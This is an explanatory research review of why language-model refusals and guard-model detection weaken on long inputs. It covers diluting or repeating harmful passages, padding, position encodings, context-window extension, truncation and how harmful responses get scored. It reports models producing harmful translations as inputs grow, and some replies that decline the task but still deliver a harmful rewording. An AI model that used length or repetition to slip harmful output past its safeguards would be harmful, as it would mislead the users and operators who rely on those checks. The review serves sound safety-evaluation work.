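*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this spreading is unavoidable once the input is long enough. If the scores stay within fixed bounds, no single weight can exceed e^δ/n, where n is the number of tokens and δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. The paper also shows that scores do stay within bounds in models with a finite vocabulary and ordinary attention over the whole input.

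The proof therefore shows that the weights spread out, but it doesn't show that this matters at any particular length. With δ = 15, the bound only starts to restrict the weights above 3.3 million tokens, more than three times the documented windows of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

A model can resist the spreading by widening the gap. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the necessary gap grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If k important tokens have the same high score and together need a share c of the weight, the gap must be at least

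Δ = ln[c(n − k) / ((1 − c)k)].

For one important token to keep 60% of the attention, the gap has to grow from 5.0 at 100 tokens to 8.7 at 4,000 and 12.2 at 128,000. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) gives this spreading as the reason models fail to find the right document as the number of documents grows. One correction the researchers study multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the input's size, so the gap widens at the necessary rate.

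### Why this fits dilution better than repetition

When researchers dilute a harmful passage, n grows and k stays the same, so the passage loses weight unless the gap widens. When they repeat the passage, n and k grow together. Forty copies of a 100-token passage with one high-scoring token contain 40 such tokens and 3,960 others. Their combined weight is

40e^5 / (40e^5 + 3,960) = 0.60,

exactly as with one copy. Spreading alone therefore predicts no change under repetition and can't explain why harmful responses rose on Llama 2 and Llama 3.

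Chen and colleagues found this pattern inside six guard models. They measured how much attention the token where each model gives its verdict directed to the unsafe sample, the filler and the surrounding template. As the filler grew, it drew attention away from the unsafe sample. When they repeated the unsafe sample instead of adding filler, it received a larger share of the attention in the longest inputs than in the shortest. They conclude that length by itself does not take attention away from unsafe text.

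But attention can't be the whole explanation, even for guard models. With repetition, average recall of unsafe inputs still fell by about 18 points over the same range of lengths. A guard model may therefore give unsafe text more of its attention and still miss it more often. The comparison is imperfect because the recall figure covers 13 guard models, some of which may have reached their context limits.

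The attention explanation is supported for guard models reading diluted text, but it remains a conjecture for refusals in chat models. One reason to doubt it for chat models is that Fu and colleagues restored most of GPT-oss-20b's safe responses at 64,000 tokens by adding a reminder to consider harm, so the model must still have had access to the relevant text.

Results on recognizing harmful content are also mixed. Ghorbanpour and Fraser report that recall on Qwen2.5 and Mistral stayed relatively high when the input contained 50 to 100 harmful sentences. But their diluted lists had at most 200 sentences, so at least a quarter of each of these inputs was harmful. This doesn't show that the models would notice a single harmful passage in a long document.

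### Less attention to the instructions

Repeating a passage makes everything else, including the instructions, a smaller share of the prompt. If attention were equal across all tokens, a 20-token instruction would receive 17% of it next to one 100-token passage and 0.5% next to 40 copies. A safety instruction at the start of the prompt could lose its influence this way.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) measured the share of Llama 2 7B's attention that went to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The share fell over successive turns, and the model also drifted away from its instructions. Within a single reply, however, the share levelled off, whereas it would have kept falling if the model attended equally to all tokens. The paper presents the loss of attention and the drift as occurring together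 and leaves open whether one causes the other.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a causal experiment that also points to declining attention as the cause of the drift. But the paper warns that attention weights are not a measure of how much information gets through, because some tokens, known as attention sinks, receive a lot of weight without passing on anything specific to the prompt. A better test is whether the prompt can still be read from the model's internal state.

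Diluted instructions do not explain the repetition results well. For the length test, Chu and colleagues describe only a translation task and the supplied text, with no safety instruction for the repeated copies to dilute. If a model gave less attention to the instruction to translate, it should give confused output or do something else, as several models did, rather than produce more harmful translations. Dilution is therefore unlikely to explain the Llama models' results.

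The position of harmful text also affects how often models respond harmfully. Chu and colleagues placed one harmful passage among four harmless ones and changed only its position. Llama 3's harmful response rate peaked at 0.800 when the passage came third, and Llama 2's peaked at 0.511 when it came fourth. On Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo, the rate was lowest when the passage came last. Input length and the share of harmful text were constant, so neither can explain these differences.

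One possible cause is that models attend less to the middle of an input than to its ends. *Jet-Long* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of long-context models. But position can't explain the rise under repetition, because the copies fill every position, including the last.

### Safety training on short inputs

A rival explanation is that developers mostly use short inputs when training models to refuse, so the refusals don't carry over fully to long ones. Unlike the spreading of attention, this could affect repeated passages, because a 3,000-token input would be unusual whatever it contained. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Grok 4 Fast's loss of ability, and attribute the varying refusal patterns among the models they tested to differences in safety mechanisms and training.

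The best evidence for this explanation is the training experiment by Huang and colleagues in *LongSafety*. As the explanation predicts, adding long documents to otherwise identical safety examples raised the safe-response score on long inputs by a further four to five points.

The same experiment also provides evidence against the idea that long examples work because they match the length of the test. If that were the reason, they should help mainly on long inputs, but they also helped on the short, adversarially worded requests in SALAD-Bench.

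| Model and test | Before safety training | Short examples | Long examples | Advantage of long examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, long inputs | 43.2 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, short adversarial requests | 5.9 | 13.8 | 33.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, long inputs | 51.4 | 59.1 | 63.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, short adversarial requests | 7.3 | 14.7 | 35.7 | 20.9 |

The long examples had a much larger advantage on the short test. The two tests use different scales and formats, so their points are not directly comparable, but the models evidently learned something from the long examples not specific to length. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with short questions, the two kinds of training produced nearly equal scores.

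Safety training also carried over to inputs longer than the 32K tokens used in training. For five of the six models, the gain on test inputs of up to 128K tokens was about as large as the gain at 32K or larger. The gain for the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, shrank from 7.4 points to 1.4. The average test input was about 42,000 tokens, though, so many inputs were not much longer than those in training.

Results from other models also limit how far this explanation applies. Five of the six open-weight models that Fu and colleagues tested still responded safely to at least 98 of 100 explicit harmful requests at 64,000 tokens. Either their developers used long safety examples, or refusals learned on short inputs can persist on much longer ones.

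The explanation also does not predict whether padding will make refusals more or less common. With padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused more often and Grok 4 Fast refused less often. Unfamiliar inputs could cause either change, so these results give the explanation little support.

Another gap in the training data, a lack of translation tasks among the safety examples, could explain why models translate harmful text at all. Chu and colleagues read 500 of the HH-RLHF safety examples and found none that resembled a translation task. But the task was the same at every length in their experiment, so this gap can't explain why the Llama results changed as the number of copies grew.

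It is therefore a conjecture that safety training on short inputs explains the Llama models' behavior. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of one base model to refuse, one on short inputs and the other on long inputs. They would then give both models the same repeated passages, with repeated harmless text as a control. If only the model trained on short inputs refused less as the number of repetitions grew, the explanation would be well supported.

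### Refusal signals inside models

Refusal rates reveal only the outcome. With open weights, researchers can also examine a model's internal state while it reads the input and look for activity associated with refusal. The usual method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). It takes the average internal state on harmful instructions, at a chosen layer and token position, and subtracts the average on harmless ones:

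r = average(harmful) − average(harmless).

The result is called the refusal direction. The strength of the refusal signal for a new input is how far the model's internal state points in that direction. Changing the internal state along this direction changes whether the model refuses, so the signal affects refusals and isn't only correlated with them.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that the refusal signal in Qwen3-14B weakens as the reasoning text gets longer. This result is about long reasoning rather than long documents.

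For long inputs, researchers would need to track whether a model recognizes harm as well as whether it refuses. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness is most evident at the last token of the user's instruction, while refusal is more evident in the tokens after it, just before the reply. Measuring at only one of these positions could miss a change in either recognition or refusal.

Measuring the two signals in Llama 3 with one to 32 copies of a passage would narrow down the cause of the rise. If both signals weakened as copies were added, the model would probably be getting worse at detecting the harm. If only the refusal signal weakened, the model would still be detecting the harm but refusing less often. The researchers would have to calculate the directions separately at each length, since a direction derived from short prompts may not mean the same thing in a long input.

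### How rotary position embedding works

Most recent open-weight models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), according to *Jet-Long*. RoPE splits the vectors that a model compares in each attention head into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. It then rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a token at position m, the pair (x, y) becomes

(x cos mθᵢ − y sin mθᵢ, x sin mθᵢ + y cos mθᵢ), where θᵢ = b^(−2i/d).

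Here d is the number of dimensions per attention head, b is a constant called the base, and i numbers the pairs from 0 to d/2 − 1. Each pair rotates at its own speed. When the model compares the current token, at position m, with an earlier one at position j, only the difference between the two rotations matters. Apart from a constant factor, the attention score is

s = Σ |qᵢ| |kᵢ| cos((m − j)θᵢ + φᵢ),

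where |qᵢ| and |kᵢ| are the lengths of the two tokens' pairs and φᵢ is the angle between them before rotation.

The 128 dimensions form 64 pairs. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair takes about 54,400 tokens to complete one full turn, so a 4,096-token window covers about 27 degrees.

| Pair | Tokens per full turn | Rotation over 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1st, the fastest | 6.3 | 652 turns |
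| 33rd | 628 | 6.5 turns |
| 46th | 4,080 | Just over one turn |
| 56th | 17,200 | 86 degrees |
| 64th, the slowest | 54,400 | 27 degrees |

If a developer trains this model only on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, the first 46 pairs go through every angle during training, but the other 18 do not. At a distance of 8,000 tokens, the slowest pair reaches 53 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training. The model can still calculate a score, but training has not made that score meaningful.

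Some researchers also use RoPE to explain weaker refusals inside the context window. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) argues that rotation lowers the attention score of a safety instruction as reasoning moves the model further from it. The paper derives this effect rather than measuring it, and the formula doesn't guarantee it. Rotation changes the direction of a pair without shortening it, so a score can rise or fall with distance. A slowly rotating pair that starts in perfect alignment still contributes 89% of its maximum after 4,096 tokens. Distance may weaken many scores in practice, but the claim that this causes lost refusals is a conjecture.

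Long distances are also rare in training, even when they aren't new. A sequence of L tokens contains L − D pairs of tokens that are exactly D apart, so in a 4,096-token sequence, a distance of 100 occurs 3,996 times and a distance of 4,000 only 96 times. Du and colleagues link the accuracy losses they measured to a bias of this general kind, which models acquire in training. With 30,000 tokens of masked filler, Llama 3.1 8B lost 50.0 points on a coding test, compared with 19.4 when the filler was visible blank space. Masked filler receives no attention, so the loss in that case must come from the distance or the masking itself, not from attention spread over the filler.

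The evidence supports the position explanation for accuracy, although Liu's objection to masking still applies. The explanation is less convincing for the rise in harmful responses on Llama 3. In a full 8,192-token sequence, 4,992 pairs of tokens are 3,200 tokens apart, so that distance is not rare. And when passages are repeated, a copy is always close to the start of the reply.

### Prediction error beyond the trained length

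To measure the effect of unfamiliar positions, researchers give a model ordinary text and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. They usually report the results as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability falls to one in a thousand, perplexity rises to 1,000.

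An early remedy for this problem, position interpolation (2023), rescales positions so that their angles fall back into the trained range. *LeRoPE* (2026) credits it to Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied guard models, and still describes rescaling as the standard solution.

Later experiments confirm that the loss begins at a definite length. *Beyond Real* (2025) compared RoPE with an extended version of it in models of 376 million and 776 million parameters. Perplexity began to rise at the same point with both encodings, once the text exceeded the supported length, but it rose more slowly with the extended version.

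*Jet-Long* attributes the failure to unseen angles in the slow pairs and to attention that spreads out as the input grows. The sudden onset helps to separate these two possible causes, because attention spreads gradually. With a score gap of 5, the weight of the important token falls from 3.5% at 4,096 tokens to 1.8% at 8,192, with no sudden change at the trained length. A rise that begins at that length fits unseen angles much better, though spreading may add to the loss at greater lengths.

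If positions are the cause, changing only the encoding should change the loss, and several experiments have found that it does. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) compared encodings in models trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested on books at up to ten times that length. The paper's alternative encoding, PoPE, handled the longer text well without further training. A rescaled version of RoPE received additional training but deteriorated significantly on text longer than that training covered. Plain RoPE did worse in larger models than in smaller ones, so size alone does not seem to solve the problem.

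*LeRoPE* describes models that learn the rotation speeds during training instead of using fixed ones. They predict text better than models with ordinary RoPE within the trained length, but without rescaling they deteriorate more sharply beyond it. A general lack of ability would not produce this pattern, because the models that deteriorate more sharply are also the ones that predict text better within the trained length.

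*Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) avoids new angles entirely by using position encodings that reuse a fixed set. After training at a length of 768 tokens, perplexity and accuracy at finding a planted code both stayed nearly flat up to 16,000 tokens, about 21 times the training length. They did not stay flat with three rescaled versions of RoPE, even though the models differed only in how some of their layers encoded position.

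These experiments show that models with RoPE predict less accurately beyond their trained length, and that the size of the decline depends strongly on the encoding. There is good evidence that angles not seen in training cause the decline, since encodings that avoid new angles largely prevent it.

The link between high perplexity and garbled output is less certain. In a perplexity test, the model predicts each token of an existing text from the correct preceding tokens, so its mistakes don't affect later predictions. When it generates text, each poorly chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so errors can accumulate until the output is meaningless. This probably happened when Chu and colleagues let their open-weight models run past the context window. That is an inference, because they did not measure perplexity, and the experiments on position encoding used much smaller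 models with no safety training.

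## Making a model generate beyond its context window

Chu and colleagues let the open-weight models in their length experiments generate text beyond their context windows. These were presumably Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, the four open-weight models in that part of the study. None of them produced meaningful output, and most of the text was garbled or meaningless.

The researchers don't report the input lengths, number of texts or software settings for these runs. They also don't say whether the input alone exceeded the window or the models passed the limit while writing. If Llama 2 receives 3,000 tokens of text, it has 1,096 tokens left, so it starts to translate or refuse within the window and only the end of a long reply can run past the limit. If it receives 5,000 tokens, it is already past the limit when it starts to reply.

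Either way, the runs can't show whether models still refuse requests beyond the context window, because a model that writes only garbled text neither refuses nor translates.

### An undocumented method

Chu and colleagues cite *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) for their method. This Liu is a different person from the critic of masked padding. *Lost in the Middle* tested how well models answer questions when the relevant passage is at the start, in the middle or at the end of a long input. Each input contained 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which held the answer.

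Two of the models in *Lost in the Middle* ran beyond their training lengths. Google trained Flan-T5-XXL on sequences of 512 tokens and Flan-UL2 on inputs of up to 2,048. With 10 passages, which fit within 2,048 tokens, Flan-UL2's accuracy varied by only 1.9 percentage points depending on where the answer appeared. With 20 or 30 passages, it did worse when the answer was in the middle. Liu and colleagues report a similar trend for Flan-T5-XXL. Both models still answered questions, so running past their training lengths did not garble their output.

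The 10-passage inputs must exceed Flan-T5-XXL's training length of 512 tokens, although the caption to these results lists them as within the training length of both models. Ten passages average between 1,476 and 1,750 tokens on the models with published counts, roughly three times that length. Flan-T5-XXL was therefore fairly insensitive to the position of the answer even well beyond its training length.

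The Flan models have two advantages over the models in the harmful-text experiments. They sort the distances between tokens into a fixed set of categories, and all distances above 128 tokens share one category, so a longer input never produces a new one. RoPE, which the Llama models, Vicuna and Gemma use, also represents relative distance, but distances beyond the training range produce new angles. The Flan models also process the input and generate the output with separate parts of the network, so a long input doesn't move the output to higher positions the way it would in a model that treats both as a single sequence.

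Liu and colleagues kept Llama 2 within its limit by discarding 20 of the 2,655 test questions, whose inputs exceeded 4,096 tokens. They report 30-passage results for the 16K version of GPT-3.5 Turbo but not for the standard version, whose 4K window could not hold the average input of 4,419 tokens.

Liu and colleagues may also have exceeded the limit in another test, which asked models to find one value in a list of paired random identifiers. The longest list, with 300 pairs, averages 16,192 tokens on MPT-30B, which has an 8,192-token window, and 21,467 tokens on LongChat-13B, which has a 16,384-token window. Liu and colleagues write that all models did almost perfectly on 300 pairs when the question came both before and after the list. Taken literally, this includes MPT-30B and LongChat-13B, but the researchers may have meant only the models that could hold the list.

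The front page of the code repository for *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) explains how to build the test inputs and refers readers to a separate file for running the models. The front page doesn't describe a way to exceed a context window.

The paper that reports the garbled output therefore does not document how it was produced, and the paper it cites for the method describes no procedure that clearly fits. Chu and colleagues most likely raised the length limit and left the models otherwise unchanged, as in the Flan tests. With RoPE, that would be expected to produce the kind of output they saw.

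### One long input, five ways to handle it

Suppose a user asks a model with a 4,096-token window to summarise a 6,000-token report and allows 512 tokens for the summary. The sequence needs 6,512 positions, 2,416 more than the window has. The operator can handle this in several ways, each of which gives the model different input.

| Technique | Input tokens the model can use when it starts to write | Positions by the end of the summary |
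|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | All 6,000 | 0 to 6,511 |
| Rescale positions | All 6,000 | 0 to about 4,095, in steps of 0.63 |
| Keep only recent tokens | The last 4,096 | 0 to 4,095 if the software renumbers them |
| Keep the first four and recent tokens | The first 4 and the last 4,092 | 0 to 4,095 if the software renumbers them |
| Truncate the input | 3,584 | 0 to 4,095 |

A study that reports only "6,000 tokens of input" could have used any of these methods, so two such studies might have tested different text and different model behaviour.

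### Raising the limit

Serving software usually reads the maximum length from a configuration file that comes with the weights. An operator can enter a larger number, which lets the software accept longer sequences but doesn't change the model.

The model then processes the full report at its ordinary positions. When it generates the first word of the summary, 1,904 of the 6,000 input tokens, or 32%, are farther from that word than any two tokens are from each other in a 4,096-token training sequence. The slowest pair in the previous section's RoPE example, which turned 27 degrees over 4,096 tokens, turns 43 degrees over 6,512 tokens.

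The evidence on quality comes from the garbled runs and from small models, whose prediction error rose once the text exceeded the supported length. Neither shows how far past its limit a chat model can go before its output becomes unreadable. The output may be much better at 50 tokens over the limit than at 5,000. Researchers could find the point of failure by lengthening a harmless document in small steps and asking for the same short summary each time.

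The software can also cause the failure. Some programs store a precomputed table of RoPE's rotations for positions up to the documented maximum. If an operator raises the limit without extending the table, the program may look up entries that don't exist and pass invalid numbers to the model. The output would be garbled even if the model could have handled the longer text. Chu and colleagues ran their open-weight models with vLLM, which has used such tables, but whether this affected their runs can't be determined without knowing the settings they used.

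A safety result from generation beyond the context window is informative only if the model can still do a harmless version of the task at the same length. If it can't, a low rate of harmful responses reflects the model's general failure at that length, and a fluent apology may be a fragment of familiar text rather than a refusal based on the input.

### Rescaling positions

Position interpolation squeezes a long sequence into the range of positions that the model knows. The operator multiplies every position by

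4,096 / 6,512 ≈ 0.63.

The last token of the report moves from position 5,999 to about 3,773, and the last token of the summary from 6,511 to about 4,095. RoPE can use fractional positions because it can rotate a pair by any angle. The model processes all 6,000 tokens, and no distance between tokens exceeds the range covered in training.

The drawback is that interpolation moves neighbouring tokens closer together. The fastest pair normally turns 57 degrees from one token to the next, but only 36 after interpolation. The model relies on these fast pairs to tell the order of nearby words, and in training they always turned by their full angles.

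YaRN reduces this problem by treating fast and slow pairs differently. With its usual settings for Llama models, it works as follows on the 64 pairs in the earlier example:

1. The 21 fastest pairs, which complete more than 32 turns within the trained window, keep their original speed.
2. The 18 slowest pairs, which complete less than one turn, slow down by the full factor of 0.63.
3. The 25 pairs in between slow down by intermediate amounts.
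4. The model multiplies its attention scores by a constant, about 1.09 for this input, which makes attention slightly more concentrated.

The last step partly offsets the spreading of attention in longer inputs. None of the steps deletes any text.

Developers usually train the model further after rescaling so that it adapts to the new spacing. LMSYS's *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* (2023) introduced an early example, LongChat, as a chat model that could handle up to 16K tokens. LongChat's developers started from the first Llama model, which had a 2,048-token window, divided all positions by eight and trained the model on sequences of 16,384 tokens.

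Liu and colleagues included LongChat-13B in their question-answering test. Inputs with 10 passages averaged 1,750 tokens, so most would have fitted in the original window. Inputs with 30 passages averaged 5,182 tokens, about two and a half times the length of that window. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly when the relevant passage came first or last.

| Model | Passage first, 10 passages | Passage first, 30 passages | Passage last, 10 passages | Passage last, 30 passages |
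|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 72.1 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 55.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 60.2 | 51.6 | 59.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (16K) | 76.9 | 73.4 | 62.5 | 63.7 |
| Claude 1.3 (100K) | 63.1 | 59.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |

LongChat lost 5.2 points with the passage first and 3.4 with it last, and MPT lost more in both positions. LongChat's performance therefore did not collapse beyond its original window. Its lowest score at any position with 30 passages was 51.3%, well above the 35.0% it achieved without any passages, so it was clearly using text that would not have fit in the original model's window.

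MPT is an imperfect comparison because its developers also extended its context window. They first trained it on 2,048-token sequences, then on another 50 billion tokens in 8,192-token sequences. It uses ALiBi, a position encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens, so longer inputs don't produce unfamiliar angles.

Extending a model's context window doesn't guarantee that the model will use the longer text well. LMSYS reports that LongChat-13B found material in long conversations up to twice as accurately as other open models, including a version of MPT whose listed window of 84K tokens was about five times as long as LongChat's. LMSYS helped develop LongChat and so had an interest in the comparison, but listed window size was evidently a poor guide to how accurately these models found material.

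In the test with random identifiers, Liu and colleagues noticed that LongChat also sometimes wrote code to look up the requested value instead of giving the value. This happened on inputs of about 10,000 tokens with the relevant pair near the start. Measuring refusals or checking for garbled text would not catch this failure, because the output was readable and on topic.

Rescaling lets the model read the whole input during a safety test, but the result describes the modified model and may not hold for the original. If developers trained the model further, they also changed the parameters that its refusals depend on, and the new training examples may have contained few or no refusals.

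Rescaling positions can also affect short inputs. LongChat divides positions by eight regardless of input length, so even a 100-token request has compressed positions. Some software rescales only when the input exceeds the original window and leaves shorter inputs unchanged. A study that compares the original model on short inputs with a rescaled model on long ones can't separate the effect of length from the effect of rescaling unless it also runs the short inputs through the rescaled model.

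### Keeping only recent tokens

As a model reads, it caches intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. Software can limit this cache to 4,096 tokens instead of extending the range of positions. It then removes the oldest token's results whenever a new token arrives.

When the model starts its summary of the 6,000-token report, the cache holds the last 4,096 tokens of the report. Each token the model generates then replaces the oldest token in the cache. When the model generates its 512th output token, the cache holds 3,585 input tokens and the 511 output tokens already written.

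The simplest version of this method tends to fail because it removes the first few tokens, which in many models act as attention sinks, drawing heavy attention regardless of their meaning. Their attention weight then shifts to other tokens, and the output often breaks down. Permanently keeping about four initial tokens usually prevents this. The software also has to number tokens by their position in the cache, from 0 to 4,095, rather than in the full text. Otherwise, the distances between the initial tokens and the recent ones will still grow beyond those the model was trained on.

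With this correction, a model can write fluently for a very long time, and its perplexity can stay low. But low perplexity is weak evidence that the model still has the information it needs. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a longer context improved the prediction of only a few tokens. Removing distant text will therefore hardly change average perplexity, even if one of those few tokens is the name or number the user asked for.

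It is also harder to define what the model has read than it is with truncation. If the software processed the report in order, the stored results for token 3,000 reflect the tokens before it, including those the cache has since dropped, so some information about the deleted text can survive indirectly. If the software instead recomputes the cache from the remaining text, that information is lost.

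Refusals are hard to count when early tokens have been dropped from the cache. If a harmful passage appears at the start of the input and the model later writes a harmless summary of the rest, it may have refused to summarize the passage, or it may no longer have had access to it. The four permanent tokens are also too few to preserve standing safety instructions, since they typically cover a start marker and a word or two. An operator who wants to keep such instructions has to reserve enough of the cache for all of them.

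Some programs remove tokens in large blocks. In llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, an option called context shifting discards the older half of the text when the window fills up, apart from any initial part that the operator has chosen to keep. For example, a 3,900-token document fills a 4,096-token window after 196 tokens of output. The program then drops 2,048 tokens, leaving about 1,852 tokens of the document and the output so far. If the task is translation, the model has lost more than half of its source text, most of it not yet translated. The rest of the translation might be fluent but omit or invent large parts of the text.

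### Truncation

Truncation deletes text before the model reads any of it. The software first reserves room for the output:

4,096 − 512 = 3,584.

Truncation keeps 3,584 of the report's 6,000 input tokens and drops the other 2,416, or about 40%. The model was trained on all the remaining positions, so its output should be as fluent as for any other input of that length.

The software determines which 2,416 tokens are cut. *Lost in the Middle* uses prompts that start with an instruction to answer from the search results, followed by the passages and then the question. Cutting from the start of such a prompt removes the instruction, while cutting from the end removes the question and, in a chat model, can also remove the marker that opens the model's turn. Cutting from the middle keeps the instruction and the question but loses passages. Repeating the instruction at both ends means that one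 copy remains after a cut at either end.

Removing text sometimes barely affects accuracy. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave models the passages that a search system had ranked highest and varied how many they included. Using 50 passages instead of 20 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1 point on Claude 1.3, so cutting the 30 lowest-ranked passages would have lowered it very little. This applies to text that a search system has already sorted by relevance, whereas software that simply deletes the oldest or newest 40% of a report does so regardless of relevance.

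Cutting text from the middle of an input isn't always safe, but a model may use that text poorly even when it fits in the context window. Given 20 passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 53.8% of questions correctly when the relevant passage was tenth, compared with 56.1% when it received no passages.

Truncation can produce a misleading result in any of the main kinds of length experiment:

| Input of 6,000 tokens | What the model reads after truncation to 3,584 | Possible misreading |
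|---|---|---|
| 60 copies of a 100-token passage | About 36 copies | More copies have no further effect |
| One passage at the start, followed by harmless text, cut from the start | Only harmless text | The model has become safer |
| One passage at the end, preceded by harmless text, cut from the start | The passage with less harmless text than intended | More dilution has no further effect |
| A request followed by padding, cut from the start | Only padding | The model ignores or fails to understand the request |

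With repeated passages, the curve would flatten where truncation begins, because every longer input is cut to 3,584 tokens. The safety results beyond that point would all describe inputs of that length, but the flat curve could look like evidence that refusals are stable at much greater lengths.

If a guard model and a chat model truncate the input differently, the guard model may approve text that differs from what the chat model processes. Operators can avoid this mismatch by truncating the input once, before either model receives it.

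### What common software does at the limit

An operator may not choose any of these techniques deliberately, because the software has a default. Three widely used open-source programs had different defaults in releases from 2025. Their developers change these defaults often, so a study should report the software version as well as the settings.

| Program | Default response to an input that is too long | Other behaviour that an operator can select |
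|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Rejects it with an error | A higher limit, rescaled positions, or truncation that keeps the end |
| Hugging Face Transformers | Warns, but usually passes the whole input to the model | Rescaled positions, or truncation that usually keeps the start |
| llama.cpp server | Rejects it with an error | A larger context, rescaled positions or context shifting |

vLLM's server checks the requested output as well as the input. It would reject the 6,000-token report outright, but it would also reject a 3,900-token report with a 512-token summary, because together they exceed 4,096. An operator who tries to set a limit above the one in the model's configuration gets an error too, unless they explicitly override it. Chu and colleagues used vLLM's default values for settings they don't mention, and those defaults would normally have prevented runs beyond the window. They must have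 changed a setting or used other software for these runs.

In Transformers, the tokenizer warns when a sequence is longer than the model's maximum but shortens it only if the user asks. A second warning appears when generation is about to pass the limit, and says that the result may be an error, worse performance or no visible change. A researcher who runs thousands of inputs automatically could easily overlook both warnings. With a RoPE model, the program may then continue at positions the model did not see in training, so Transformers makes it easiest of the three to exceed a window by accident.

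The llama.cpp server used context shifting by default until 2025, so long conversations could lose their older half without an error. Operators can also set the window size in llama.cpp, and they often choose a smaller window than the model supports to save memory. A model with a documented window of 128K tokens may be running with only 4K or 8K.

"Truncation" can also mean deleting either end of the input. The usual setting in Transformers deletes the end, while the option in vLLM deletes the beginning. If two teams report truncating the same harmful document to 3,584 tokens, one may have tested the first 60% of it and the other the last 60%.

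Researchers can detect silent shortening fairly easily by comparing the number of input tokens they sent with the number the software processed. They can also put a different harmless code word at the start, middle and end of a test document and ask the model to repeat all three. If a word is missing from the answer, the software may have deleted it or the model may have overlooked it, but researchers can usually tell which happened from the token count. Neither check would reveal tokens that the software removed from the cache during generation, so researchers also need to log any shift.

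### Refusals after a window extension

No published test appears to compare refusals in the same open-weight chat model before and after an operator extends its window with one of these techniques. Published evidence on extended windows mostly concerns perplexity, retrieval and question answering.

The long-document test by Huang and colleagues comes closest to testing extension. Qwen2.5 7B chose safe answers at nearly the same rate when they raised the input cap beyond its standard window. But the test was multiple choice, so it doesn't show that the model would still refuse in its own words. Hadeliya and colleagues saw DeepSeek-V3.1 refuse more often near its limit, but this isn't evidence about extension because it is unclear how full the model's window was.

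A direct test would need few models but several comparisons. For a model with a 4,096-token window, researchers could use the following:

| Version of the model | Input length | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 and 3,000 tokens | The effect of length within the original window |
| Rescaled, no further training | 500 and 3,000 tokens | The effect of the new positions |
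| Rescaled and trained further | 500 and 3,000 tokens | The added effect of the training |
| Both rescaled versions | 6,000 tokens | The effect of length beyond the original window |

Each version would receive the same harmful documents and a matching set of harmless ones, with a short task that keeps the output well within the limit. The harmless set would show whether the model can still do the task at 6,000 tokens. If it can, and it refuses the harmful documents less often than at 3,000 tokens, the extension has probably preserved the model's abilities better than its refusals. If refusals already fall at 500 tokens after rescaling, the cause is the modification, not the input length.

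## How scoring changes the measured effect

Long inputs can make a model's output confused or unreadable, and researchers have to decide how to count such responses. Depending on their choice, they may conclude from the same data that harmful output becomes either rarer or more common as inputs grow.

### Four outcomes

| Outcome | Definition | Example, when the task is to translate a harmful document |
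|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines the task | It replies that it will not translate the document |
| Harmful response | The response contains harmful material | It translates the document |
| Harmless or confused response | The text is readable, but neither declines the task nor contains harmful material | It asks the user to stop sending the same text |
| Garbled output | The text has no usable meaning | It writes strings of unrelated words |

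Some responses fit both the "refusal" and "harmful" categories. Chu and colleagues found replies in which the model declined to translate a text and then offered a politer version that was still harmful. These should count as harmful because the user still receives harmful material. A program that checks only for an apology would count them as refusals.

Some recent studies measure several of these outcomes separately. *INSEP* (2026), which describes a defence against attempts to remove refusal behaviour from open-weight models, also measures coherence, defined as the share of responses that are well-formed text without repetition loops, cut-off fragments or gibberish. This helps identify models that get low harm scores by writing nonsense. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the refusal rate alongside the rate of unsafe output, to distinguish models that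 refuse from models that comply harmlessly.

### Two denominators

The numbers in this example are invented. A model receives 100 harmful documents in a short version and again in a long one.

| | Short inputs | Long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 75 | 30 |
| Harmful responses | 25 | 20 |
| Confused replies | 0 | 10 |
| Garbled outputs | 0 | 40 |
| Harmful responses as a share of all inputs | 25% | 20% |
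| Harmful responses as a share of coherent responses | 25% | 33% |

Harmful responses can be counted as a share of all inputs or as a share of coherent responses. An operator needs the share of all inputs to estimate how much harmful text a system will produce as it stands. The share of coherent responses leaves out unreadable output, so it comes closer to measuring whether the model's refusals still work.

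The harmful response rate over all inputs fell by five points only because 40 responses were garbled. The model did not become safer, and it refused 45 fewer documents. If the operator fixed the garbling, perhaps by rescaling the model's positions, some of those 40 documents might lead to harmful responses. If the other 60 responses stayed the same, the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

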